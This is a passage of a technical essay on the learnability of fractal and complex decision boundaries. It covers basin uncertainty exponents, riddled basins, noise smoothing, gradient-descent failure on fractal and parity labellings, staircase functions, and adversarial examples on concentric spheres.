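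Lecué also proved that no method can beat n^(−(D−d)/D) on every labelling in this class. If the labelling is unrestricted, then for any method and any n, some clean labelling leaves an expected error of at least 1/(8e), or about 4.6%. *On the Statistical Optimality of Optimal Decision Trees* (2026) notes that Scott and Nowak found best possible rates for decision trees in 2006 by counting the boxes that the boundary crosses, but that it is unclear how their assumptions relate to the usual kinds of smoothness.

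The lower bound applies to the hardest labelling of a given dimension, and a learner with more information about the edge can do better. If an edge of dimension 1.43 is the graph of a function, cutting the error tenfold takes about 570 times the data instead of 3,200 times, because the learner has to find only one height in each column. The scattered patches produced by Newton's method don't have an edge of this kind, but they follow from a one-line formula, and a learner that found the formula would need almost no data.

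The size of the boundary matters as well as the exponent. *Classifying basins of attraction using the basin entropy* (Daza, Wagemakers and Sanjuán, 2022) compares one black disc with N smaller discs of the same total area. Both boundaries are smooth, so α = 1 for each, but the total perimeter of the small discs is √N times as long. With 10,000 discs, the perimeter is 100 times as long and about 100 times as many inputs lie very close to it. At realistic sample sizes, a smooth edge in many pieces can therefore be harder to learn than a simple fractal. The fractal is sure to be harder only once there is enough data to resolve every piece of the smooth edge.

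### Wada boundaries and riddled basins

An ordinary fractal boundary has zero volume, and every input off the boundary lies in a region where all inputs have the same label, though that region may be tiny.

Three or more regions share the whole of a Wada boundary, such as the one between the three basins of Newton's method for z^3 = 1. *Symmetry Transfer to Basins and Enhancement at Basin Boundaries* (2025) gives the general argument that all k basins for z^k = 1 share one boundary for every k ≥ 3.

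Daza and colleagues tested what this does to prediction. They took Newton's basins for an equation with ten roots and merged the labels one by one until only two were left. The boundary stayed where it was, so α didn't change either. To measure the remaining uncertainty, they divided the plane into small boxes and computed the entropy −Σ p log p for each, where p is the share of the box that belongs to each basin. For m basins with one common boundary, the average over all the boxes is

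S ∝ ε^α log m.

Going from two basins to three raises this by 58%, but going from nine to ten raises it by only 5%. Sharing the boundary among more labels therefore doesn't change how much extra data it takes to cut error tenfold, but it does make guesses near the edge worse. Near an ordinary edge, a classifier can usually narrow the answer to two labels, while near a Wada edge with ten labels, all ten are possible.

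Riddled basins are much worse for prediction. In a riddled basin, any ball around any point, however small, contains a positive volume of another basin, so the whole basin is part of its own boundary. The boundary has positive volume and its box dimension equals D, so α = 0 and better precision doesn't reduce the share of uncertain starts. If every basin is riddled by the others, the basins are called intermingled. According to Aguirre and colleagues, scientists were suspicious of the discovery when it appeared in 1992, because it meant that a deterministic system could be unpredictable in practice. Riddled basins occur only under special conditions, such as a particular symmetry in the system.

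*Riddled Basins of Attraction in Systems Exhibiting Extreme Events* (2017) reports an α of about 7.5 × 10^(−7) in a model of two coupled neurons. If that value is taken literally, cutting uncertainty tenfold would require improving precision by a factor with more than 1.3 million digits. The learning curve, which scales as n^(−α/D), would also be nearly flat.

Even so, predictions in a riddled basin can sometimes beat chance. Daza and colleagues compare two systems that both have α = 0. The first is a pendulum with friction and a regular push, whose basins look like white noise. Its average entropy is about log 2, or 0.69, the maximum for two labels. The second has an average entropy of about 0.4, which is what you would get if every small box were split 14% to 86%. With that split, always choosing the local majority would be right 86% of the time, compared with 50% for the pendulum.

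### How many inputs lie near the edge

One reply to faul_sname is that an ordinary fractal edge affects few inputs. If a Koch curve one unit wide sits in a unit square divided into 81 × 81 boxes, covering the curve takes about 256 of the 6,561 boxes (3.9%), compared with 81 (1.2%) for a straight line. With boxes a ninth as wide, the curve's share falls to 0.8%. A classifier with an example in every box can label more than 95% of inputs correctly without capturing any detail smaller than a box.

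Some questions can be answered without locating the edge. To estimate the share p of all starts that belong to a basin, one can run the process from N random starts and count how many end up there. The typical error is √(p(1−p)/N), whatever the boundary looks like. For p = 1/3 and 10,000 starts, that is about half a percentage point. *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (2016) found that such estimates are still meaningful when the boundaries are fractal.

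However, some fractal edges take up nearly all the space at any practical resolution. Wagemakers and colleagues studied the Duffing oscillator, a standard model of a vibrating system with two resting positions. On a grid of 1,000 × 1,000 starting points, about 96% had a neighbour with a different destination. They also estimated a box dimension of 1.95 for the basin boundary of a pendulum that swings above three magnets. That makes α about 0.05, so reducing the uncertain starting points tenfold would require 10^20 times better precision. For a classifier with a realistic number of examples, basins like these are hardly better than riddled ones, even if the boundary has zero volume.

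### Noise in the inputs

Noise in the inputs can remove the fractal. Let y(x) be 1 if the correct label of x is A, and 0 if it is B. Suppose a sensor reports x when the true input is x + u, where the error u follows a bell curve g with standard deviation σ. The same reading can now come with either label. If the true inputs are evenly spread, the probability of A is the average of y over all the inputs that could have produced the reading:

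p(x) = ∫ y(x + u) g(u) du = ∫ y(v) g(v − x) dv.

In the second form, x appears only inside g. As x changes, a smooth bell curve slides over a fixed pattern of labels, so p is smooth however rough the pattern is, even for riddled basins. The slope of p is never more than 0.4/σ, so moving the reading by a tenth of σ changes the probability by at most 4 percentage points. The best possible classifier answers A wherever p is above 1/2, so its edge is where p = 1/2. For bell-curve noise, this set consists of smooth pieces unless p is 1/2 everywhere.

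But noise leaves the labels of readings within about σ of the fractal edge uncertain, and no amount of data can fix this. The share of such readings is roughly proportional to σ^α. For Newton's basins, reducing the sensor's noise to a tenth removes about 73% of the resulting errors, compared with 90% for a smooth edge.

*Final state sensitivity in noisy chaotic scattering* (2021) models particles that leave a region through one of several exits. As the noise increased, the uncertain area grew outward from the fractal boundary, and its parts merged into smooth shapes. The exponent relating uncertainty to noise was 0.109 at one energy and 0.231 at a higher one. At the lower energy, a tenfold cut in noise removes only about a fifth of the uncertainty.

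The amount of data also matters. If σ = 0.001 in a unit square, the learner needs about a million examples before the spacing between them is as small as σ. With far fewer, it can't resolve the scale at which noise smooths the edge, so its error falls about as slowly as it would without noise. When the inputs are exact numbers, as with Newton's method on a computer, there is almost no noise to smooth the edge.

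### Evidence about everyday categories

Some familiar categories have rough edges. Aguirre and colleagues quote Benoit Mandelbrot's estimates of 1.25 for the dimension of the British coast and 1.14 for the border between Spain and Portugal. A classifier that labels positions on a map as "land" or "sea" therefore has a roughly fractal edge, at least down to the scale at which waves and tides blur the coastline. At a dimension of 1.25, reducing the error to a tenth takes about 460 times as much data.

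There is no similar evidence for categories of photographs, such as "robin" or "chair". Researchers can measure the exponent of a basin boundary because a computer can rerun the process from almost identical starting points. Wagemakers and colleagues used pairs of starting points between 10^(−2) and 10^(−6.5) apart for Newton's basins. People can't reliably label photographs that differ by so little. Most image files also store only 256 levels of each colour, so the smallest change to one value is about 0.4% of its range. If people disagree about a borderline photograph, its label is a probability, which may vary smoothly even if each person's edge is rough.

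Newton's basins are fractal because the same unstable step acts on the input repeatedly. A classifier may face a fractal edge if its labels are the outcomes of such a process, as with the planet encounters or the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection whose basins Shena and colleagues trained a network to predict. Whether a bird is a robin doesn't depend on an unstable process acting on the pixels of its photograph, so Newton's method gives little reason to expect a fractal edge there, though that isn't evidence for a smooth one. The shape of the true edge could still matter for the colour photographs in which García and Petersen saw no clear gap between classes, but nobody has measured it.

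## The view that gradient descent misses labels carried by fine detail

A nearest-neighbour classifier needs examples from every small patch of a fractal labelling. A deep network could in principle need far fewer examples, because its layers can repeat the rule that generates the fractal. The third view is that gradient descent fails to find weights that do this when most of the labels depend on fine detail.

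Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, studied a family of fractal labellings that deep networks can express with few weights. They proved that gradient descent gets almost no signal from some of these labellings, and tested training on others experimentally.

### Folding a fractal

Their fractals come from repeated shrinking. K_0 is a cube in d dimensions, and F_1, …, F_r are maps that each shrink the cube and place the smaller copy inside the original, with gaps between the copies. Each new set consists of r shrunken copies of the previous one:

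K_n = F_1(K_{n−1}) ∪ … ∪ F_r(K_{n−1}).

Points in K_n are labelled positive and all others negative. Half of the examples are positive, and these keep a small distance from the edge. K_n is built in n steps, so the labelling has n levels of detail, whereas a true fractal takes infinitely many steps.

The simplest case is the Cantor set, which is built by removing the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on. After n steps, 2^n intervals remain, each 3^(−n) long.

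A network can label these points by undoing one step at a time. If x is in the left third, it computes 3x, and if x is in the right third, it computes 3x − 2. If x is in the middle third, it adds 1 to a counter. The first two rules stretch both copies to full size and lay one over the other, so the next layers can handle them together. For example, 0.2 goes to 0.6, which is in the middle third, so 0.2 lies in a second-level gap. The point 0.7 goes to 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 and back to 0.7, so it is never in a gap.

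Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proved that a network of depth 2n + 1 with 5dr neurons per layer can label all n levels perfectly in this way. For 40 levels of the Cantor set, that means 81 layers of 10 neurons.

A shallow network can't reuse its work like this. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions, and within each region its output changes along a straight slope. Two separate pieces of K_n can't share a region, because the output would have to go from positive to negative and back along a straight line. The network therefore needs at least r^n regions, and at depth t this requires a width of at least

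(d/e) r^(n/(td)).

At depth 2, 40 levels of the Cantor set take at least 386,000 neurons per layer.

Researchers call a gap like this a depth separation. Matus Telgarsky gave a well-known example using a tent-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Each time the function is applied to its own output, the number of peaks doubles, so the number grows exponentially with depth. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), for any large enough L, a network with on the order of L² layers and L² neurons can compute a function of this kind, but any ReLU network with at most L layers and 2^L neurons has an average error of at least 1/32 on it.

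Newton's basins don't consist of exact copies, so the folding construction doesn't apply to them directly. In *Layer-wise Geometric Approximation Rates for Deep Networks*, Zhang, Shen and Xu (2026) give a more general construction, a network in which each added layer refines the approximation by one scale. The error bound depends on how much the target changes over distances of that scale. For a labelling with uncertainty exponent α, halving the scale multiplies the bound by 2^(−α). If the task is to tell the starting points that reach 1 from all others, with α = 0.57, about six more layers of 20 neurons cut the bound tenfold. However, the construction uses sine functions and packs the fine detail into a few weights of extremely high precision. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether training would learn the scales in the same order.

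### The approximation curve

Two sets of examples from the same fractal can differ greatly in how much the fine levels matter. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz measure this with the approximation curve P(j), the share of examples that a classifier gets right if it uses only the first j levels and labels everything inside K_j positive. This classifier misclassifies only the negative examples in finer gaps.

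If there are five levels and the negative examples are divided equally among them, P rises by 10 percentage points with each level, from 50% to 100%. If all the negative examples are in the finest gaps, P stays at 50% through level 4 and jumps to 100% at level 5. A classifier that has learned four levels is therefore right 90% of the time in the first case but only 50% of the time, no better than chance, in the second.

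The curve also limits what shallow networks can do. A network deep enough for j levels can reach an error of 1 − P(j). In one dimension, if every interval gets an equal share of the examples, a network that is too shallow can't do much better. For example, a depth-2 network with fewer than 128 neurons per layer has an error of at least 99.9% of (1 − P(24)) on the Cantor set.

### Why the gradient vanishes

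The main theorem is about the Cantor set and a network with random initial weights. Write h(x) for the network's output and y for the correct label, +1 or −1. The theorem uses the hinge loss, which equals 1 − y h(x) as long as the output is between −1 and 1. The gradient for a weight w is then the average of

−y ∂h/∂w

over all examples.

Each ReLU neuron has a threshold where its output bends. After n′ steps of the Cantor set's construction, the remaining intervals have total length (2/3)^n′, so the chance that a randomly placed threshold falls inside one of them shrinks quickly as n′ grows. If none does, the network's output is a straight line on each interval, and ∂h/∂w has the form a + bx there.

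Now suppose that all the negative examples are in the finest gaps. Each interval then contains equally many positive and negative examples, and by symmetry both groups have the same average position, the middle of the interval. The averages of a + bx over the two groups are equal, so they cancel. The gradient is exactly zero, and the network's error is 1/2.

If some negative examples lie in coarser gaps, they provide some signal, but not much. For a network of depth t and width k, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ, no weight has a gradient larger than

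5(P(n′) − 1/2),

provided that (3/2)^n′ > 4tk²/δ and the labelling has more than n′ levels. If 2% of the negative examples lie in the first n′ levels, P(n′) is 0.51 and the limit is 0.05.

This condition requires extremely fine detail. For a network of depth 5 and width 100, and a failure probability of 0.1, (3/2)^n′ must exceed 2 million. The smallest suitable n′ is 36, so the labelling needs at least 37 levels, and its pieces are then about 2 × 10^(−18) wide. Double-precision numbers just below 1 are about 10^(−16) apart, which is too coarse to distinguish neighbouring pieces over most of the interval. In single precision, which is common in training, neighbouring pieces become indistinguishable after about 15 levels.

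The theorem's initial weights are so small compared with the fixed starting bias of 1/2 that no neuron's input can be negative. The network therefore starts out linear on the whole interval from 0 to 1, and the same cancellation happens even if all the negative examples are in the first, widest gap, so a zero gradient at this start doesn't distinguish fine labellings from coarse ones. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz say that a similar result holds for smaller biases. With those, thresholds can fall inside the interval, and the level of detail matters.

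The theorem also covers only the exact gradient at the start of training. The positions in a random batch don't cancel perfectly, so the weights will move. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz argue that these random steps are very unlikely to help because the loss is flat almost everywhere. This is plausible for random weights, but it isn't a proof about the whole course of training.

### Experiments with five levels

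The experiments use much coarser fractals. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz trained networks on four five-level fractals in the plane, using 50,000 training examples and a million steps of Adam. They tried six approximation curves for each fractal, from coarse to fine. The table gives the test accuracy of the best depth-5 network for each curve. Guessing would score 50%.

| Fractal | Pieces | Curve 1 (coarsest) | Curve 2 | Curve 3 | Curve 4 | Curve 5 | Curve 6 (finest) |
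|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierpinski triangle | 243 | 98% | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% | 98% |
| 2D Cantor set | 1,024 | 99% | 97% | 91% | 93% | 76% | 78% |
| Pentaflake | 3,125 | 90% | 84% | 72% | 68% | 60% | 56% |
| Vicsek fractal | 3,125 | 86% | 71% | 65% | 59% | 57% | 59% |

Depth helped on the coarsest curve, where the best accuracy on the 2D Cantor set rose from 74% at depth 1 to 99% at depth 5. On finer curves, accuracy fell sharply for every fractal except the Sierpinski triangle. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz suggest that the triangle is easy because it has relatively few pieces.

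On the coarsest curve for the 2D Cantor set, each level contributes a tenth of all examples. A network with 99% accuracy on that curve must therefore classify most examples correctly at every level, including the finest. Even if all its mistakes were at one level, the same weights would score more than 90% on the finest curve. Training on the finest curve reached only 78%, although much better weights exist.

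Lack of data is also an unlikely explanation. The training set has about 24 positive examples for each of the 1,024 pieces, so copying the label of the nearest example should do better than 78%. That leaves the optimisation error as the most likely cause.

The theorem doesn't explain these failures, because five levels are far fewer than 37. Spectral bias is a more likely explanation, since the finest pieces correspond to rapidly varying patterns. The experiments therefore support the third view more directly than the theorem does, but they covered only synthetic fractals, one of which didn't fit the pattern.

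### From the Cantor set to a general conjecture

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjectured that something similar is true for all labellings. Suppose some deep network gets every label right, but the best possible error gets exponentially close to 1/2 as networks become shallower. They expected that gradient descent would then fail on the deep network too, with high probability. If they are right, gradient descent can teach a deep network only those labellings that a shallow one can approximate slightly better than chance.

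*The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2021) proves part of this view. Each component of the gradient measures the correlation between the labels and a function of the input, ∂h/∂w. At ordinary initial weights, this function doesn't change very steeply, so a wide enough three-layer network can approximate it. If no such network correlates with the labels, then ∂h/∂w doesn't either, so the gradient is close to zero and the weights barely move. The same argument then applies at the next step.

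Suppose that no three-layer network can lower the loss below its trivial value by more than 1/A. Leaving out constants, T steps of gradient descent on a deep network with p weights then lower the loss by at most

T²√p/A.

With a million steps, 10 billion weights and A = 10^30, that is about 10^(−13).

Telgarsky's function meets this condition. Malach and colleagues use a version with two labels that alternate in stripes of width 2^(−n) along one coordinate. With n = 100, a network with 10 layers of 20 neurons can beat guessing by at most about 10^(−11). A network with 100 layers can label the stripes perfectly, but gradient descent can't find the weights. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) notes that Telgarsky's separation relies on extreme oscillations, and stripes this thin are far too narrow for any measurement to resolve.

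The proof assumes exact gradients, although Malach and colleagues say it extends to gradients with added random noise. It applies to smooth activation functions and not directly to ReLU. It also treats the number of inputs as fixed, because the width of the three-layer network grows exponentially with that number.

Stochastic gradient descent, which trains on random batches, is a harder case. Malach and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Abbe and Sandon that training on one example at a time can imitate any efficient learning algorithm. No limit of this kind can therefore hold for every architecture and starting point. However, the result requires a specially built network, with different parts set up for different jobs, so it doesn't show that ordinary networks can learn everything.

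Many depth separations are also too mild for the theorem to apply. For example, three-layer networks can easily express some functions that depend only on the distance from a centre, while two-layer networks need exponentially many neurons to do so. Malach and colleagues note that two-layer networks still seem able to approximate these functions roughly, and leave open whether networks can be trained to learn them to high accuracy.

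### Parity

In the second hard case, which isn't geometric, an input is a string of n bits, each +1 or −1. The label is the product of the bits in a hidden subset S of the positions, so it is +1 if an even number of those bits are −1. This function is called a parity, and the number of positions in S is its degree.

Changing any bit in S changes the parity label, so every input is next to the true boundary. The pattern also has no coarse version, because someone who knows all the bits in S except one still has only a 50% chance of guessing the label correctly. In this respect, parity resembles a fractal labelling whose approximation curve stays flat until the last level.

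A small network can compute any parity. Gradient descent has trouble because it has to distinguish among 2^n possible subsets using averages. Let q(x) be ∂h/∂w for some weight, scaled so that its average square is at most 1, and let c_S be its correlation with the parity on S. Two different parities are uncorrelated over random inputs, so the squared correlations for all subsets satisfy

Σ c_S² ≤ 1.

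There are 2^n terms, so their average is at most 2^(−n), and a typical correlation is no larger than 2^(−n/2). For 30 bits, that is about 1 in 33,000. Detecting a correlation of size c takes about 1/c² examples, so it takes about a billion to determine whether the labels increase or decrease a weight. If S is known to have 10 positions, there are only about 30 million possible subsets, and each gradient takes about that many examples.

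Slightly more than n examples usually contain enough information to identify S, because each gives one equation about which positions belong to S, and ordinary elimination can solve these equations. But elimination uses individual examples, while gradient descent uses averages over many. Theorists study this limitation with statistical-query algorithms, which can use only approximate averages over the data. Michael Kearns proved in the 1990s that no efficient statistical-query algorithm can learn all parities. Malach and colleagues later showed that these algorithms can efficiently do slightly better than chance on a class of labellings if and only if some kernel method of moderate size can approximate every labelling in the class slightly better than chance.

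Parities of low degree are easier. For d input bits and degree k, *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites a conjecture that standard fully connected networks need on the order of

d^(k−1)

gradient steps when k is at least 2. Other researchers have proved this under certain assumptions. With 100 bits, degree 3 takes about 10,000 steps and degree 10 takes about 10^18. Revealing one of the hidden bits lowers the degree by one, which is one reason why supervising the intermediate steps of a task helps.

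Experiments in which networks learn parities therefore use small subsets. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) tests training methods on parities of 2 hidden positions among 400, 3 among 100 and 4 among 50. Each case has at most about 230,000 possible subsets.

The error barely changes for a long time and then falls. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) describes earlier work that explains the delay. For suitable networks, the gradients for the relevant positions differ slightly from those for the others, and gradient descent gradually amplifies this difference before the error visibly improves. A flat error curve therefore doesn't prove that training has failed.

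### Staircases and leaps

A parity of high degree becomes much easier if the target also contains simpler terms. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, compared a lone parity with a sum that they call a staircase:

x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + … + x_1x_2⋯x_k.

They used 30 bits and k = 10, and trained the same five-layer network, 40 neurons wide, on both targets with the same settings. On the lone product of ten bits it did no better than a trivial guess. On the staircase, which contains that same product as its last term, the error fell almost to zero. (The network had to predict the value of the sum, so this was regression, not classification.)

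The network learned the terms in order. The first term, x_1, correlates directly with the target, so gradient descent finds it easily. The network then only has to find one more bit to get x_1x_2, and so on up the staircase. Each step has at most 30 candidates, instead of 30 million at once.

Abbe and colleagues proved that a network trained one layer at a time can learn any function with this property in a reasonable number of steps, provided the function doesn't have too many terms. They also conjectured that removing the lower part of the staircase makes the function unlearnable for ordinary networks, even though other statistical-query algorithms can learn it.

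Later work replaced the strict staircase condition with a number called the leap. It is the largest number of new bits that any term adds when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. The staircase has a leap of 1, and a lone parity of degree 10 has a leap of 10. The function x_1 + x_1x_2x_3x_4 has a leap of 3, because the second term adds three bits. Estimates of training time use the leap in place of the degree, so a function with very complicated terms can still be easy to learn if simpler terms lead up to them.

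### Learning what shallow networks cannot

*Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (Ren, Wang and Lee, 2026) studies functions whose terms can double in degree at each step. Its main example starts with products of two bits, such as x_1x_2 and x_3x_4. Each later level multiplies neighbouring products together, giving products of four bits, then eight, and so on up to the product of all d bits. With 1,024 bits there are ten levels, and each contributes a tenth of the function's average square. The last term is the parity of all 1,024 bits.

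They proved that a network whose depth grows with log d can learn such functions efficiently. Each layer tests products of features that earlier layers have found and keeps the useful ones, so the network doesn't have to search all 2^1024 possible products. A network of fixed depth and moderate width can't approximate the same function closely if its activations are smooth and its weights are not too large. Once d is large enough, its root-mean-square error is at least 1/4, however well it is trained.

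This result is compatible with the conjecture by Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, even though a deep network learns a function that a shallow one can't approximate well. The conjecture covers only labellings that shallow networks can't approximate even slightly better than chance. Here a shallow network can do slightly better than chance, because it can compute the products of two bits, which make up a tenth of the function in the 1,024-bit case. A deep network can therefore turn a small advantage over guessing into a nearly perfect answer, as long as intermediate steps connect the two. The training method is again artificial, because it handles one layer at a time and the proof assumes random input bits.

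*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) shows that when there are no intermediate steps to learn, training can fail without gradient descent getting stuck in a bad local minimum, where every small change to the weights makes the error worse. The result is for tree tensor networks, a simplified kind of model that combines its inputs by multiplication along the branches of a tree. These models can express parities, so they contain the same hard targets as neural networks.

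Furman and colleagues proved that, for every target such a model can express, any setting of the weights that isn't optimal has a path to lower error along which the error never rises. Gradient descent can still get stuck near saddle points, where the gradient is zero but some directions lead down. For a parity of n bits, there is a saddle near the half-learned solution where moving the weights a small distance δ reduces the error by at most about δ^(n/2). With n = 30 and δ = 0.1, that is about 10^(−15), so the slope is too small for gradient descent to follow even though a path down exists.

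These models can express the labelling rules whether or not training can find them, and none of the rules creates a bad local minimum of the kind the theorem excludes. Furman and colleagues conclude that any explanation of why training succeeds must depend on the labels people actually use, because an explanation that applied to all labels would also apply to parity.

### How far worst cases bear on natural data

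For fractals, the share of labels that fine detail determines depends on where the inputs lie. If inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, the first 36 levels of the Cantor set determine the labels of all but about one in two million. The theorem's hardest case draws all its examples from the remaining inputs. Most labels in Newton's basins also don't depend on fine detail if the starting points are evenly spread.

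The third view applies much more strongly to riddled basins, because they have fine detail everywhere. The same is true when someone has selected inputs that cluster near an edge, for instance by keeping only the cases that were difficult for an earlier classifier.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz observe that deeper networks often do better on real data, but shallower ones still do well. Natural categories therefore don't meet the condition under which their conjecture predicts failure. Abbe and colleagues cite experiments in which networks trained on real data first fit a linear classifier and then improve on it, much as they learn a staircase function. Furman and colleagues mention another proposed difference between parity and learnable targets. In learnable targets, parts of the pattern correlate with the label on their own. For example, a patch of fur makes "cat" more likely even before the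 network has found the ears, whereas a single bit of a parity gives no information about the label.

Natural data may also have the kind of hierarchy that makes fine detail learnable. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models* proves that deep networks can learn certain artificial grammars, in which simple symbols combine into larger units level by level. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, argue that natural data has structure at many scales, which in images run from overall composition down to texture and in language from topic down to grammar. They conjecture that a trained network captures this structure only down to some resolution and treats anything finer as noise. Their paper is a research agenda and doesn't measure that resolution for a particular classifier.

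Some practical tasks resemble parity. Checksums change when a single bit changes, and cipher designers remove any simple correlation between parts of the input and the output. Photographs of animals mostly aren't like this, but a small share of a data set could be. Suppose a coarse pattern determines 95% of the labels, and the other 5% depend on a parity of ten fine details, with no simpler terms that could be learned first. Gradient descent could learn the coarse pattern, guess the rest and reach 97.5% accuracy. More training of the same kind would then bring almost no improvement, even if the network had enough neurons to label every input correctly.

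## The view that training misplaces even a simple edge

Networks also make mistakes near edges that have no fine detail. The best-known cases are adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. The changes are often too small for a person to notice. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) traces the discovery to a 2014 paper by Szegedy and colleagues.

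Training uses gradients to change a network's weights so that the loss falls, and an attacker can use them to change the input so that the loss rises, leaving the weights fixed. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose each number runs from 0 to 1 and the score for the correct label changes by 0.01 per unit of change in any of them. Changing every number by 8/255 in the harmful direction lowers the score by 0.96. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically move the score by only 0.017. A classifier can therefore do well on noisy images and still fail on images in which an attacker has changed each number by no more than the noise did.

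### Two concentric spheres

Nobody can write down the true edge between classes of photographs, so it is hard to tell whether a classifier's errors come from the edge's complexity or from the learner. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) therefore uses a problem with a very simple edge. The inputs lie on two spheres in 500 dimensions with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3, and the classifier must tell which sphere each input is on. Any surface that separates the two spheres classifies every input correctly, and a sphere of radius 1.15 lies midway between them.

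A ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere. A search using gradient steps that stayed on the sphere, so the correct label never changed, did find errors. From a random point on the inner sphere, the nearest error found was on average only 0.18 away, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The same search found no errors when the problem had fewer than 100 dimensions.

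A simpler network shows what goes wrong. Its units square their inputs, so its decision boundary is always an ellipsoid. In suitably rotated coordinates, the boundary is

α_1 z_1² + α_2 z_2² + … + α_500 z_500² = 1,

and the ellipsoid reaches a distance of 1/√α_i along axis i. The network labels every input correctly if all these distances lie between 1 and 1.3, which means that every α_i lies between 0.59 and 1.

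With 50 million training points, the network got all 500 axes right. With a million, it again made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere, but most of its axes were too short or too long. Gilmer and colleagues give the number of wrong axes as 325 in their text and 394 in a figure caption.

The network can be so accurate because the errors on different axes cancel. On the inner sphere the squares z_i² add up to 1, so the left side of the equation is a weighted average of the α_i. Suppose half of the α_i are 0.5 and the other half are 1.1. Every α_i is then outside the allowed range, but for a random point the weighted average is close to 0.8, near the middle of that range, so fewer than one point in 10^30 gets the wrong label.

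An attacker can still cause an error by moving a point until the coordinates with α_i = 1.1 make up five sixths of its squared length instead of half. The move is about 0.36 long, while two random points on the sphere are usually about 1.41 apart.

### How rare errors can be close to almost every input

On a unit sphere in n dimensions, when n is large, almost the whole surface lies close to the equator, whichever point is the pole. Each coordinate of a random point is typically about 1/√n in size, which is 0.045 for n = 500. Suppose a classifier's errors form a cap around the pole that covers 1% of the sphere. In three dimensions, a point on the equator is 1.27 away from the cap. In 500 dimensions, the cap extends almost to the equator, so the distance is 0.10.

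A cap is the arrangement that keeps errors as far as possible from the other points. Gilmer and colleagues used this fact to limit the average distance d to the nearest error for any classifier on this problem. The limit is about

d ≤ z/√n,

where z is the number of standard deviations beyond which a bell curve has a share equal to the error rate. For an error rate of 1%, z is 2.33 and the limit is 0.10. Doubling the distance requires an error rate of about 1 in 600,000. They trained 60 networks of three designs, and the distances they measured were close to this limit throughout. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves a similar result that doesn't depend on the shape of the class boundary.

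Gilmer and colleagues conclude that on the spheres, the only way to move errors farther away is to make fewer of them. They present this as an alternative to theories that attribute errors to a flaw in the network or its training. But the theorem doesn't explain why there are any errors, and a classifier can avoid them on the spheres, since the ellipsoid network learned a perfect edge with enough data.

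*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that solves the problem. It links any two points that are closer than a threshold set slightly above √2. Points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart, so they all become linked. Points on the outer sphere stay isolated because they are about 1.84 from each other and 1.64 from the inner ones. Features computed from these links give a robust classifier.

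For real images the geometric limit is looser. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set that contains 1% of the MNIST digits but is on average 6.59 away from a random digit. For an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate, the nearest error was on average only 1.3 away, about five times closer than geometry requires. *From Approximation to Emergence* likewise treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry, not a proof that robust image classifiers are impossible. *Persistent Classification* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2024) measured the angles at which paths between images cross decision boundaries and concluded that the number of dimensions can't be the only cause.

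### What the loss rewards

The usual loss does little to push a network's edge to the midpoint between the classes. Suppose two examples, one from each class, lie at −1 and 1 on a line, so the best edge is at 0. If the network's edge is at 0.5 and its score rises by 20 per unit of distance, the average loss is about 0.00002, and moving the edge to 0 can't reduce the loss by more than that. Doubling the steepness of the score without moving the edge reduces the loss to about 10^(−9).

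Training can make a perfect edge worse. Gilmer and colleagues started the ellipsoid network from weights that put all 500 axes in the allowed range. With these weights, the network gave the correct label a probability of more than 99.8%. As training continued, the average loss on test data fell, but within 1,000 steps they could find errors. Lengthening one axis too far barely raises the average loss, because random points rarely lie near any one axis.

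The loss also allows a network to rely on one easy feature. Suppose ten features each equal +1 for one class and −1 for the other. A linear classifier that uses only one of them has a margin of 1, while one that weights all ten equally has a margin of √10, or about 3.2. If the network learns one feature first, it soon becomes confident. The size of the loss gradient with respect to a score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct label, so it is 50 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5. Training then does little to make the network use the other nine features. In the spheres problem, a classifier with 2,000 inputs can ignore 62% of them and still have an estimated error rate of about 10^(−14).

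### The slow drift towards the middle

Gradient descent does favour large margins if it runs long enough. With the usual losses, a confidently and correctly classified example with score s contributes to the gradient in proportion to about e^(−s). In the example on the line, the scores are 10 and 30, so the nearer example contributes about 500 million times as much and moves the edge away from itself. But both contributions shrink as the scores grow.

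Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when a linear rule can separate the data, gradient descent on a linear classifier converges to the largest possible margin. The loss falls like 1/t, where t is the number of steps, but the gap to the best margin shrinks only like 1/log t. Halving the gap therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million, and halving it again requires a trillion.

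Bending the edge doesn't seem to remove the problem. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied a network of two ReLU neurons with training examples at −1 and 1. Once each neuron responds to only one of the examples, the edge is at

x* = (b_2 − b_1)/(w_1 − w_2),

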